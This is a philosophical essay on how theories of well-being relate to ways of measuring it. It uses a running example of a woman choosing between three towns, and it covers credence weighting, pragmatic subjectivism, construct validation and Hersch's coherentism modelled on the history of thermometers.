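Fumagalli thinks a general account of well-being can help researchers correct what oppressed people say about their own lives. That is plausible if the researchers have already established the account. Otherwise, the people they correct, or anyone speaking for them, can ask why the researchers' account should take priority.

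### When the chooser's values select the theory

Everyone who chooses a theory already has values. A minister who cares most about relieving misery may find hedonism obvious, while one who dislikes officials telling people how to live may prefer the desire theory. If either then uses that theory to defend a measure, a colleague who doesn't share those values will be no closer to agreeing.

Armstrong proposed to build his theory by defining a person's basic preferences, including preferences about what to prefer, and then combining them into a single ranking. An AI system could use this ranking to decide what to do when its methods give conflicting results. But the theory starts from preferences, so it begs the question against hedonists, who would not accept it as a neutral way to decide between choices and feelings. It was also meant to cover everything people value, which is broader than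 their own well-being. Mira values her mother's comfort, so a good theory of her values should include it even if it doesn't make Mira's own life go better.

Letting Mira choose the theory, on the grounds that the life is hers, is also less neutral than it looks. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that only the life-satisfaction theory, which it treats as equivalent to Parfit's global desire theory, really lets a person decide what makes their life go well. Under hedonism, pleasure is good for Mira whether or not she agrees. Under other desire theories, getting what she wants is good for her even if she thinks it isn't. So a researcher who treats Mira's decision as making the answer true has already sided with the life-satisfaction theory. If she chose hedonism, Town A would be best for her because she had chosen hedonism. A hedonist would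 agree about the town but reject that explanation.

The researcher could instead ask for Mira's opinion as evidence. She has lived in all three towns and may have noticed something he missed. In that case she could be wrong, and he would have to weigh her reasons as he would anyone else's.

Critics of a measure can also rely on their own values without noticing. Fumagalli objects to the U-index, the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state, because very few people think of their well-being as just an accumulation of pleasant rather than unpleasant moments. This is a good objection if a measure should fit how people understand their own well-being. But a hedonist thinks people can misunderstand their well-being, so she needs an independent reason to accept that requirement.

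Still, someone's reasons for a theory aren't bad just because their values led them to it. The minister who dislikes interference may have noticed something important about people's lives. The problem arises only when the only reasons she can give a colleague are values that the colleague disputes.

### Arguments that start elsewhere

Some arguments about well-being don't rely on diaries, rents or indicator scores. One starts from the requirement that what is good for a person must be able to appeal to them. Suppose an expert tells Mira that learning Latin would be good for her, though she would never want it, enjoy it or care about it, however well she understood it. It can seem strange to say that learning Latin would benefit *her*. Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint, or the alienation constraint.

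The constraint counts against a list theory on which Latin is good for Mira whatever her attitude to it. It doesn't beg the question against every list theorist, because many people who believe in objective goods also find it plausible. Some adopt the mixed view that Parfit discussed, which also requires the person to want or enjoy the good thing. Others reject the constraint because people's attitudes can adapt to bad circumstances. If a woman is so used to confinement that freedom doesn't appeal to her, they would say that freedom is still good for her.

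The constraint also doesn't settle whether to trust choices or feelings, since a person who wants or enjoys something isn't left cold by it. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) defends a theory on which whatever a person takes pleasure in is good for them. Mira takes more pleasure in her life in A but has a stronger preference for B, and neither town leaves her cold.

Plant's objection about babies and animals provides another starting point, because almost everyone agrees that burning a baby harms it. The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends the view that something is good for a person only to the extent that they would believe, in the right conditions, that it is good for them. The objection applies to this view too, because a baby has no beliefs about what is good for it. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, raises a similar problem about adults who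 deny that anything is good or bad for anyone. It still seems possible to benefit them, for example by curing their toothache.

Defenders of judgement theories could reply that their theories may be closer to desire theories than they look. *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare* (2022) argues that judging something to be good for oneself is part of a typical desire. Defenders could also restrict the theory to adults and give another account of babies, but they would then have to explain why pain harms a baby for one reason and an adult for another.

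This argument is one of the best examples of one that doesn't beg the question, because it starts from something all sides accept. But it can't decide Mira's case. A hedonist says the burn harms the baby because it hurts, and a simple desire theorist says it harms the baby because the baby wants it to stop. Heathwood states the desire theory for "people and other subjects of welfare", which can include creatures that have wants but no opinions about their lives. The argument poses a harder problem for a desire theorist who counts only informed preferences, because it isn't clear what a fully informed baby would want.

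Desires about remote matters can change how a theory applies to Mira. Most desire theorists agree that Parfit gains nothing when a stranger he once met recovers, even though he wanted it. A critic can therefore use this example without assuming a hedonist's measure, because desire theorists already make the judgement it relies on. They have tried to exclude such desires by limiting which ones count, but Barrett (2025) thinks no particular limit has had much success. He proposes that something is good for a person when they desire it for their own sake. On this view, the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, because he wanted it for the stranger's sake.

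Barrett denies that his proposal is circular, although wanting something for my own sake might just mean wanting it because it would be good for me. One could support him by treating caring about someone as a familiar attitude that people can have without any theory of what is good for that person. Parents, for example, want things for their children's sake before they can define well-being.

If Barrett is right, Mira's choices may not favour B. She would pay 400 a month more to live in B than in A, and 200 more to live in C than in A. Suppose that 250 of the 400 is for her mother's sake, while all of the 200 is for her own. For her own sake, she would then pay only 150 more for B, so C would rank first. Desire theorists would have a good reason to change their verdict without giving up their theory or accepting anyone else's measure.

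### Discovering a theory and adopting one

These arguments are about which theory is true. A government can also adopt a theory as a rule for its officials to follow, without claiming that it is true. The reasons for adopting a theory can be quite different from the reasons for believing it.

For example, suppose one regional health office weights treatments by the public's preferences and another weights them by patients' reported well-being. The first pays for a mobility treatment and the second for a depression treatment, so patients with the same illness get different care depending on where they live. Because a single national rule would treat patients alike, a hedonist and a desire theorist could both support it without accepting each other's theories. They might also agree that the rule should be cheap to apply and easy for the public to check.

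Adopting a rule in this way settles what the offices should do, but not which treatment does patients more good. A hedonist who follows the preference weights out of fairness can still think the service is neglecting depressed people and argue for a change at the next review.

Respect for people's choices can also be a reason to adopt a rule without supporting the desire theory. A hedonist may think that Mira would be better off in A but that no official should stop her from moving to B. If the only dispute is about who gets to decide, political arguments about authority may resolve it without anyone having to determine which town is best for her.

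A decision can become circular again if the people making it start from what they want to fund. A minister who favours the mobility treatment might adopt the preference weights because they support it, then cite them to justify the treatment. She could avoid this by choosing the rule for reasons that don't depend on which treatment it supports, preferably before she knows the result.

The two questions are not completely separate, though. Fumagalli notes that people's actual preferences are usually easier to identify than their informed ones, but he thinks researchers can still be justified in using informed preferences because the theory behind them is more plausible. A government that cares about plausibility as well as ease of measurement therefore needs a view on which theory is closer to the truth. If its reasons for that view beg the question, using them to make a decision doesn't make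 them more persuasive.

Discovering the right theory would settle more than deciding on one could, but only for people who had reason to accept it. Someone persuaded of hedonism by arguments she could accept in advance would have a reason to think that A is best for Mira, if the diary is accurate. The arguments about babies and remote desires can give people such reasons, but they mostly rule out particular versions of a theory. They would not get a hedonist and a desire theorist to agree about a woman who knows that she feels best in A and wants B for her own sake.

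## Attempts to decide without settling on one theory

A government setting a budget can't wait for hedonists and desire theorists to agree. It also has a political reason not to take sides. Hersch points out in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that reasonable people disagree about what well-being is, so officials who base policy on one theory impose their own view of the good life on everyone else. Several philosophers have therefore looked for ways to use the measures without deciding which theory is true.

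### Preferences as evidence

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and can rest on false beliefs. But preferences can be good evidence of welfare. If a town's residents all eat at the same restaurant, the food there is probably good, even though their eating there isn't what makes it good.

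On this evidential account, a person's choices indicate what is good for her when she knows her options, judges competently what would benefit her, and is trying to benefit herself. Hausman decides when these conditions hold by relying on platitudes about well-being, which are claims that people accept whatever theory they hold, such as that constant pain usually makes a life worse.

The account isn't entirely neutral, because a desire theorist thinks that getting what one wants is what makes a life go well. But she can still use the method, because informed choices are also evidence of well-being if well-being consists in satisfying informed preferences.

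Mira knows all three towns, so she meets the knowledge condition. Whether she is trying to benefit herself depends on how far she prefers B for her mother's sake. The competence condition is harder to apply, because hedonists and desire theorists disagree about what she is supposed to be judging, and no platitude settles that disagreement. A hedonist will say that she judges badly, because she ranks a town she enjoys less above one she enjoys more. A desire theorist will see nothing wrong with her judgement.

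Hersch raised a different objection in 2015 and repeats it in his later paper. He argues that platitudes can support other measures as well as choices. People usually know how they feel, and health and friendship are usually good for people, so Mira's diary and her indicator scores also count as evidence. When several measures meet the conditions for trusting them but conflict, officials can't use the account to choose between them. Sometimes no measure meets the conditions, and then officials have no justification for using any of them.

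A defender could reply that preferences deserve priority because, as Hausman understands them, they are a person's overall comparisons of her options, taking everything relevant into account. Fumagalli answers that officials can rarely learn these comparisons more accurately than other things about people. An official who knows what rents Mira paid would still have to infer the comparison behind them.

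### When a policy changes what people prefer

Large policies raise a further problem because they can change the preferences economists would use to judge them. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) discusses Ljubljana, which published a plan in 2007 that included closing the city centre to cars. Many people opposed this and some protested, but the car-free zone proved popular once it existed.

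People may have feared that the shops would close, then changed their minds when the shops stayed open. If so, an economist should use their later preferences, which were better informed. But if people simply prefer whichever arrangement they are living with, they would favour allowing cars before the change and banning them afterwards, and an economist could not use their preferences to decide whether the change was an improvement.

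For a small change, such as moving the cakes in a cafeteria, an economist can ask which of a person's choices fits better with the rest of what he wants. If he is training for a marathon and regrets eating cake, his choice of fruit is probably the better guide. But a car-free city centre may also change those other wants, including how much he enjoys being outdoors and minds a slow journey.

The paper proposes treating such preferences as a range, much as Bernheim does when choices vary with the circumstances. For example, suppose an energy-efficient appliance has an even chance of saving its owner €1,500 or costing her €1,000. If she gives losses twice as much weight as gains, she values it at

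(0.5 × 1,500) − (0.5 × 2 × 1,000) = −€250

If the law allowed shops to sell only efficient appliances, she might get used to the gamble and start to weigh gains and losses equally. She would then value it at

(0.5 × 1,500) − (0.5 × 1,000) = +€250

Her preferences place the benefit to her somewhere between −€250 and +€250, so they don't show whether the law would be good for her.

On the evidential account, preferences are only evidence of welfare, so an economist can add other evidence, such as a randomised trial that measures welfare in some other way. According to the paper, the economist can use this evidence to choose between verdicts within the range, but not to justify one outside it. If a person would not favour a policy under any circumstances, the government should not impose it on her for her own good, however strong the other evidence is.

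This limit is a political principle about what governments may do, and it would decide Mira's case. Suppose she would pay between 350 and 450 a month more for B than for A, whatever order she saw the flats in. Every amount in that range favours B, so the government could not act on her diary even if the diary correctly showed what is good for her.

If a few subsidised years in A would lead her to prefer it, her range would include both verdicts, and economists could use other evidence to decide between them. But her diary ranks A above B and her indicator scores rank B above A, so Hersch's objection also applies to this evidence. The paper accepts that the quality of such evidence depends on the context, and that economists will sometimes have a range from which they can learn little.

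### Markers of well-being

Hausman gives preferences a special role. The philosopher Tim Taylor (2015) instead proposed looking for "markers" of well-being. As Hersch explains the idea, a marker is anything that is part of well-being, reliably produces it, or merely indicates it. People whose theories differ on how health is related to well-being may still agree that health is a marker.

| Marker | Hedonist | Desire theorist | List theorist |
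|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Usually prevents pain | Most people want it | Often on the list |
| Feeling happy | Part of well-being | Most people want it, and it suggests they are getting what they want | Often on the list |
| Friendship | Usually brings pleasure | Most people want it | Often on the list |

A government could use markers to decide which statistics to collect, since supporters of every theory would have some reason to want the figures. If one policy did better than another on every marker, these supporters could also agree that it was the better policy.

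The markers do not agree on which of the towns is best for Mira. She feels happiest in A, while her health and friendships are best in C. Getting what one wants is plausibly a marker too, and it favours B. Ranking the towns would require deciding how much each marker matters, and the theories differ on that. A hedonist would say that Mira's diary already records whatever her health does for her, while a list theorist may want to count her health separately.

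Hersch also worries about markers that only indicate well-being. Suppose people whose lives are going well tend to have tidy gardens. If a council sent gardeners to every house, it would get more tidy gardens without improving anyone's life. Unless an indicator is causally connected to well-being, a policy that aims at it may break the correlation that made it useful. A government would be safer trying to improve only the markers that produce well-being or are part of it. But it would then have to say which ones those are, and the theories can disagree about that.

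### What people see as good for them

Haybron and Tiberius (2012), in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, propose that governments promote whatever the people affected by a policy see as good for themselves. A policy would aim at pleasure for hedonists and at excellence for people who agree with Aristotle. They call this pragmatic subjectivism. It is a rule for policy and doesn't imply that thinking something is good for you makes it so.

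Their main argument is based on respect. If a government says it is acting for someone's benefit, that person should be able to see the result as a benefit. Officials who promoted pleasure among people who cared more about virtue would override those people's views about their own lives.

Haybron and Tiberius focus on "personal welfare values", which are fairly stable commitments that a person sees as bearing on her own well-being. They do not want governments to follow every preference. Someone can want a cup of tea without valuing tea in this sense, and can value honest courts without thinking of them as part of her own good.

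An official following this rule would ask Mira what she thinks makes her life go well. If she says that living near her mother is part of a good life for her, the answer is B. But she might say that she would live in B for her mother's sake, and that peace of mind matters most for her own life. The answer could then be A, although she would pay more to live in B. So pragmatic subjectivism can give an answer in a case where Hausman's platitudes and Taylor's markers do not.

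The answer may still be unclear if Mira has no settled view. Haybron and Tiberius accept that there is no single correct way to find out what people value, and that there is often no definite answer to what they value. They recommend including subjective well-being in a country's headline statistics because people value it so widely and deeply, and perhaps including measures of other values too.

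Hersch considers pragmatic subjectivism the most promising attempt to do without a theory, but he doubts that officials could tell which of a person's values concern her own welfare unless they had a theory of welfare. Haybron and Tiberius leave that as a practical question. They think most policy deals with values that are easy to classify, such as health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering. Hersch replies that the major theories already agree about those values, so a government that considered only them could use any of those theories and would not need pragmatic subjectivism.

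One response is to let people classify their own values. An official could ask Mira whether living near her mother would be for her own good or her mother's, and accept her answer. This might work for Mira, but it would be harder with the women in rural India who, according to the anthropologists Sen discusses, could make no sense of a question about their personal welfare. An official would have to decide for them which of their values were about themselves.

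Haybron and Tiberius also argue that nobody has direct access to what is really good for people, and that people's own views are the best available evidence because they tend not to be radically mistaken. Hersch objects to this argument too, asking how anyone could know that these views tend not to be radically mistaken without a standard to judge them by. Someone who answered that people cannot be wrong about their own good would have adopted a theory of well-being after all.

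This is a good objection to using people's values as evidence, but it doesn't affect the argument from respect. A government can respect Mira's values without knowing where she would be best off.

### Weighting the theories

People who don't know whether it will rain can still decide whether to carry an umbrella, by considering how likely rain is and how much they would mind getting wet. Someone who doesn't know which theory of well-being is true could try something similar by scoring each option under every theory, multiplying each score by her credence in that theory (how confident she is that it is true), and adding up the results for each option.

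Suppose Mira's researcher has a credence of 0.40 in hedonism, 0.35 in desire-satisfaction theory and 0.25 in objective-list theory. Suppose also that each measure accurately records what the corresponding theory counts as good. The measures are in different units, so he first has to put them on a common scale. One simple way is to give the best town on each measure a 1 and the worst a 0, and to place the other town in proportion:

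rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

B's weighted total is then (0.40 × 0.333) + (0.35 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.55. The last two columns of this table give the totals for two sets of credences, with each set listed in the order hedonism, desire theory, list theory.

| Option | Affect | Willingness to pay | Indicators | Total at 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Total at 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
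| Town A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Town B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Town C | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

With the first set of credences, B comes first and A comes last, even though the researcher thinks hedonism is more likely than either of the other theories. A does well only if hedonism is true, while B gets at least part of the available score under every theory. If he becomes more confident in hedonism and uses the second set, A comes first.

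If he splits the rest of his credence equally between the other two theories, C ranks first when his credence in hedonism is below about 27%, B when it is between 27% and 48%, and A when it is above 48%. He therefore doesn't need an exact figure, and two people with credence in hedonism of 30% and 45% can agree on B.

But someone with 100% credence in hedonism will still choose A and has no reason to accept the compromise. A ministry using this method would also have to decide whose credences to use. If it used the minister's, her opinion about well-being would determine the result.

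The choice of scale matters as much as the credences. By giving the best town 1 and the worst 0 on every measure, the researcher assumes that the gap between them is equally important under each theory. Mira's average feelings differ by only 1.5 points between towns on a scale from 0 to 10, but this difference counts as much as a difference of 8 points would.

He could use the full 0–10 scale for affect instead, so that A scores 0.70, B 0.60 and C 0.55, and leave the indicator scores as they are. But money has no natural maximum, so he has to choose one. With credences of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, a maximum of 1,000 a month gives A 0.53, B 0.56 and C 0.52. A maximum of 2,000 gives A 0.53, B 0.52 and C 0.50. The highest-scoring option changes from B to A when the maximum passes 1,600, and he can't work out where to set it from the three theories or from anything about Mira.

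If he keeps the original method, adding an option that nobody would recommend can change the result. Suppose he adds a Town D, where Mira's average feeling was 2.5 and which matches A on the other two measures. D gets a total of 0, but its low score for feeling shrinks the differences between the other three towns' scores on that measure. With credences of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, B now scores 0.72, C 0.70 and A 0.60, so A drops from first place to third.

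The researcher could avoid putting the theories on a common scale by using only how each one orders the towns. He could treat his credences as votes and compare the towns two at a time. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, B beats A by 60% to 40%, because desire theory and list theory both rank B higher. B also beats C by 75% to 25%, so it wins overall.

This method doesn't account for how much better one town is than another, and it sometimes produces no winner. If the researcher counts friendships double in the indicator score, A moves ahead of B on that measure, while C stays first. A then beats B by 65% to 35%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%, so any town he recommends loses to another.

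### The no-free-lunch objection

Hersch argues that any account that tries to guide policy without a theory of well-being must be about well-being as a whole, give useful guidance, and not depend on such a theory. He thinks every attempt so far has failed at least one of these tests.

The philosopher Sam Wren-Lewis has defended policies that promote psychological well-being on the grounds that people need it to pursue whatever kind of life they think is good. People who hold different theories of well-being could accept this argument, but it covers only one part of well-being, so it wouldn't help a prime minister divide money between health, education and defence. Hersch thinks that Hausman's account gives too little guidance, and that pragmatic subjectivism needs a standard that Haybron and Tiberius have not supplied.

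His point about pragmatic subjectivism applies more widely. Officials can use any of the theories when all of them agree about a case, but when the theories disagree, officials need a reason to follow one measure instead of another. If that reason is a claim about what is good for people, it is at least part of a theory of well-being.

Fumagalli reached a similar conclusion in 2021. He points out that supporters of the evidential account rarely say how reliable preferences must be before officials may rely on them. He also argues that officials need a theory to decide which facts a person must know before her preferences count as informed. A hedonist would want Mira to know how she will feel in each town, while a list theorist would want her to know how each would affect her health.

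A defender could reply that people know many of the relevant facts without having any theory of well-being. Fumagalli answers that they would have to know most of the relevant facts, because the ones they miss could outweigh the ones they know. He recommends that officials say which theories they rely on.

These arguments refute the claim that one can rank Mira's towns without taking a position on what is good for her. They are weaker against more modest uses of the same proposals. Markers can still identify policies that are better on every theory, and pragmatic subjectivism still gives governments a reason not to override people's values.

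Real disagreement may also be less common in politics than in philosophy. In *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, Hersch gives the example of a woman who wants to buy her husband a birthday present but finds choosing one very stressful. A desire theorist may think that buying it is good for her and a hedonist may think it is bad, but no liberal government would have a policy on birthday presents. But governments do have policies on national parks, and if most people don't want to spend time outdoors, a desire theorist might call the parks a waste of money while a list theorist calls them a good investment.

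Mira's choice of town is like the birthday present, since no liberal government would make that choice for her. But a government might have to choose between subsidising rents in B and building a clinic in A, and it would then need to know how much good each would do for people like her.

Hersch's own solution is to use the theories openly but take only the central commitment of each. For policy purposes, he counts something as part of a person's well-being if she experiences it, she endorses it, and it is real. Hedonism and similar theories supply the first requirement, desire theories the second and list theories the third. He compares this to three friends who could all watch volleyball because one likes ball games, another dislikes physical contact and the third prefers team sports.

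Under Hersch's compromise, each side has to give something up. Hedonists must accept that pleasures in the experience machine don't count, because they aren't real. Desire theorists must accept that if a scientist's work leads to the cure she hoped for, she is no better off unless she finds out. Hersch thinks both sides could accept this, since he offers the compromise as a basis for policy and doesn't claim that it is true.

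The compromise still doesn't rank Mira's towns. Her pleasant evenings in A, her life near her mother in B and her friendships in C are all real experiences, and she presumably endorses all of them. Hersch suspects that the best measure would be an index with one component for each requirement. Someone would then have to choose the index's scales and weights, as the researcher did when he weighted the theories.

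Credence weighting uses all three theories, so it isn't a theory-free account either. It gives Mira's researcher a definite answer, but he needs reasons for his credences, and these would have to come from the same arguments about experience machines, adaptation and babies that failed to settle which theory is true. He may find it easier to justify a credence of roughly 40% in hedonism than to prove it true or false, but he would still have no justification for the scale.

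### Similar proposals for AI

Some writers on AI also avoid choosing one theory. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that people will keep disagreeing about values, so AI developers should look for a fair way to choose their systems' principles rather than try to identify the true moral theory. These might be principles that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights, or ones they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. People could also vote on them. Gabriel notes that methods of combining people's views run into paradoxes, as the voting method did with Mira's towns.

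In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing, which they treat as several different goods, including health, meaning, character and close relationships. They warn that a system trained to maximise a single stand-in for well-being, such as happiness or productivity, may distort what it is supposed to promote. The systems they propose would represent several ideas of a good life and reason about the trade-offs between them, and users and communities would decide which goals to pursue.

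An assistant of this kind might show Mira how each town ranks on her feelings, her preferences and her circumstances, and let her decide. Its designers would still have to choose which rankings to show and which to put first. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can design such a system from a neutral standpoint, and that many people will inevitably find its aims less than ideal or even harmful.

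## Revising theory and measure together

In *Well-Being Coherentism*, Hersch rejects the theory-first approach and argues that researchers should use theories and measures of well-being to correct each other, giving priority to neither. This approach, called coherentism, resembles the way scientists learned to measure temperature.

Hersch starts from the "problem of coordination", which he takes from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen. To test a claim about well-being, such as that friendship increases it, researchers need a way to measure well-being. But to know that a survey measures well-being, and not just politeness towards interviewers, they need a theory of what well-being is. If that theory needs support from claims they can test, their reasoning is circular. Van Fraassen concluded that nobody can answer "What is this quantity?" and "What counts as measuring it?" independently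 of each other.

### How thermometers got started

Scientists once had this problem with temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they overcame it.

People first judged temperature by touch, which is crude but is enough to distinguish a hot stove from a cold one. The first instruments were thermoscopes, which could show that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. People had reason to trust a thermoscope because its readings mostly agreed with what they felt. If the liquid in the tube had fallen whenever someone held it near a fire, nobody would have thought that a rising column meant more heat.

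Once people trusted thermoscopes, they could use them to correct touch. Suppose someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in warm water, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, but a thermoscope gives only one reading. It makes sense to trust that reading, even though people first trusted thermoscopes because the readings matched what they felt. Touch is right often enough to support the instrument, but in this case the two hands feel different temperatures in the same water.

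The next step was to add numbers. Scientists marked the height of the liquid at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between the marks evenly:

t = 100 × (L − L₀) / (L₁₀₀ − L₀)

where L is the current height and L₀ and L₁₀₀ are the heights at the two marks. This formula gives the true temperature only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. To check that, a scientist would have to compare its height with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer that is already known to be accurate.

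The assumption matters because different liquids give different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, reproduces this comparison:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because of how scientists defined the scale. In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when he varied how he made them. Mercury thermometers disagreed when they were made from different kinds of glass, but air thermometers did much better. Chang stresses that Regnault was lucky, because this strategy doesn't always single out one type.

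Theory became more important later. According to the NYU notes, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to look for a concept of temperature that didn't depend on any particular thermometer. Scientists could then ask how accurate even the air thermometer was.

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Scientists respect their existing knowledge as an achievement but assume it needs improving, and they use it to build something that can correct it.

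### Two ways to avoid the problem

Hersch thinks philosophers and social scientists have mostly ignored the problem of coordination. Under the theory-first approach, a philosopher who has settled on hedonism has nothing to learn about well-being from the people who run surveys.

He argues that many social scientists lean towards operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who proposed it in 1927, held that strictly speaking two procedures give us two concepts. An operationalist could say that Mira's diary measures well-being\*, her rents measure well-being\*\*, and her indicator scores measure well-being\*\*\*. These results can't conflict, because they are about different things. But Mira still has to decide where to live, and she doesn't know which of the three matters most to how well her life goes.

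Researchers can learn a lot this way, including which policies raise each number. Few of them are strict operationalists, and many are careful not to claim too much. Kahneman, for instance, said that his total of momentary feelings was only one element of a theory of well-being. Bridgman himself allowed people to use one word for two procedures in practice, as long as the procedures gave consistent results wherever both applied.

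Hassoun illustrates what can go wrong without a theory with a UN poverty index that combined three indicators without a rationale for their selection or weights. Hersch agrees that this would be a serious fault, but points out that Hassoun didn't need a theory of poverty to find it. A coherentist could also find it by starting with the index and looking for a theory that would support it. If there were none, researchers could change the index or drop it.

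### Checking a questionnaire

Psychologists already use a partly similar method, called construct validation. To test whether a questionnaire measures what its designers intended, they check whether the answers correlate with other things in the ways they would expect from background knowledge. For example, people who score higher on a well-being questionnaire should tend to be healthier, but their scores should have little to do with their eyesight.

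In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) illustrate the method with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people how far they agree with five statements about their lives. Its designers found that a single underlying factor could account for 66% of the variation in the answers, which suggested that all five statements measured the same thing. They also compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from long interviews. The correlation was 0.43, which is acceptable in this field, although it means the scores account for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings.

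Answers can also be consistent because someone who describes everything favourably will agree with all five statements. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019) suggests that this tendency, known as halo bias, may explain much of the consistency in people's scores. The designers had looked for a similar problem by comparing their scale with a questionnaire meant to detect socially desirable answers, and found a correlation of only 0.02. This check depended on the second questionnaire being valid, but Replication Index argues that it really measures agreeableness and conscientiousness. If so, the low correlation doesn't rule out halo bias.

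Alexandrova and Haybron think construct validation is a good method in principle, because it tests a measure against everything researchers know, including theory. But they call the way psychologists use it "theory avoidant", because psychologists pay close attention to statistics and largely ignore what philosophers have said about which states are good for people. Many poor measures pass the statistical tests, because almost everything in this field correlates with almost everything else.

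People's ratings of their lives as a whole correlate more strongly with material prosperity than their reports of feeling do. Reports of feeling correlate more strongly with whether people were treated with respect the day before, had friends to count on or learned something new. Some researchers have concluded that life ratings are the better measure because they respond more to circumstances such as income and good government. But if hedonism is true, those circumstances may matter less to well-being than the researchers assumed. Both measures pass the usual tests, and further correlations can't show which things a good measure ought to track.

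### If observation never bears on what well-being is

Construct validation can support a theory only if researchers are willing to change the theory when the results go against it. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum 2023) illustrates this with two theories about university students. According to one, students do well by developing their talents and powers of reflection, and according to the other, by having more positive than negative states of mind.

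Suppose the first theory predicts that students who score high on a scale of self-discovery will have better emotional health, but a survey finds no connection. Suppose also that the second theory correctly predicts how scores on its own scale relate to income, social life and satisfaction. Other things being equal, construct validation favours the second theory. Defenders of the first can blame their questionnaire for a while, but if the predictions keep failing, they should eventually consider changing the theory.

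Some philosophers would reject this procedure. They think we find out what well-being is by reflecting on cases and arguments, and that survey results can never decide the matter. Lange and Grünbaum call this position methodological non-naturalism. Someone who holds it could say that the survey shows only that developing one's talents doesn't improve emotional health, and that doing so may still be good for students.

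A coherentist might reply that science has made progress by letting observations change its theories. Lange and Grünbaum object that this begs the question, because the coherentist's opponent denies that changing a theory of well-being in response to survey data would be progress. They seem right. But they also point out that the opponent's position separates the philosophy of well-being from the science and makes it harder to answer people who doubt that anyone can measure well-being at all.

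But observation can matter to these philosophers in a more limited way. If they rely on judgements about the experience machine, they should want to know whether the people making those judgements understood the case. Löhr found that many people, including philosophers, had imagined it wrongly. His finding can give us less reason to trust a judgement used against hedonism, though it doesn't show what is good for anyone. A philosopher can accept this without agreeing that correlations could establish a theory of well-being.

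### Whether the thermometer comparison survives

In *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, Fumagalli objects that well-being is not like temperature, because saying that a person has well-being is partly saying that she has something worth having. A physicist can measure the temperature of a bowl of water without deciding whether warmth is good.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova calls a claim such as "commuting reduces well-being" a "mixed claim", because it is an empirical generalisation about something whose definition depends on a standard of value. She argues that scientists should keep these claims and develop principles for using them.

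Iteration may still be possible when values are involved, since people often change their minds about what is good for them after seeing how things turn out. The greater difficulty is that Mira's diary and her choices are each consistent, and she accepts what both show. The thermoscope, by contrast, corrected touch in a case where touch gave contradictory results. The students in the cold-water experiment were similarly inconsistent, because they apparently wanted less pain but chose more.

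The scientists also had an advantage that researchers on well-being may lack. Van Fraassen thinks the problem of coordination disappears if we remember that at every stage scientists could already measure other things. For example, they could measure the height of a column of mercury before they knew exactly how it related to temperature. Hersch concedes that it is less clear what could play this role for well-being.

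So two combinations of theory and measure could each remain stable. One group of researchers might accept hedonism and rely on diaries, while another accepts the desire theory and relies on choices:

| Finding | Hedonism with diaries | Desire theory with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mira feels best in A | A is best for her | Feeling good is only one of the things she wants |
| Mira would pay most to live in B | She is mistaken about her own good, or wants B for some other reason | B is best for her |
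| Colostomy patients feel fine but would give up years of life to be healthy | The trade would be bad for them unless it made them feel much better | Their moods don't show how much the condition harms them |

Each group can explain the other's evidence without changing its own view, and could do the same with new evidence. Fumagalli similarly objects that many combinations of theories and findings are coherent, and that coherentists haven't agreed on how to choose between them. He thinks the problem is especially severe for coherentists because neither the theories nor the findings settle the choice. That seems less certain, since a researcher who starts with theory also has to choose between several theories and then between several measures. But if Regnault had found two types of thermometer that passed his tests but disagreed, he too would have needed another reason to choose between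 them.

Hersch admits that coherentism may be a dead end for well-being. The NYU notes quote Chang's remark that coherentism's real potential appears when we treat it as a philosophy of progress "rather than justification". It can guide researchers who already want to improve a shared body of knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that people who start with different views will agree.

### Bishop's network and Alexandrova's contexts

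The philosopher Michael Bishop wants theories of well-being to fit both common-sense judgements and scientific findings. He assumes that people are generally good at recognising well-being, even if they make some systematic mistakes. His theory is that well-being consists in being in a "positive causal network", in which good things in a person's life help to sustain one another. For example, a woman's friends might give her confidence, which helps her at work, and her success there might make her more cheerful company.

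Bishop's theory could explain why so many things in this field correlate with each other. It might also favour Town C for Mira, if her health, training and friendships there support one another. But a hedonist could agree that the network exists and say it is good for her only because of the pleasure it produces. Hersch objects that Bishop fits his theory to the findings of one field, positive psychology, without requiring the psychologists to change anything. The theory also may not fit the measures economists and doctors use.

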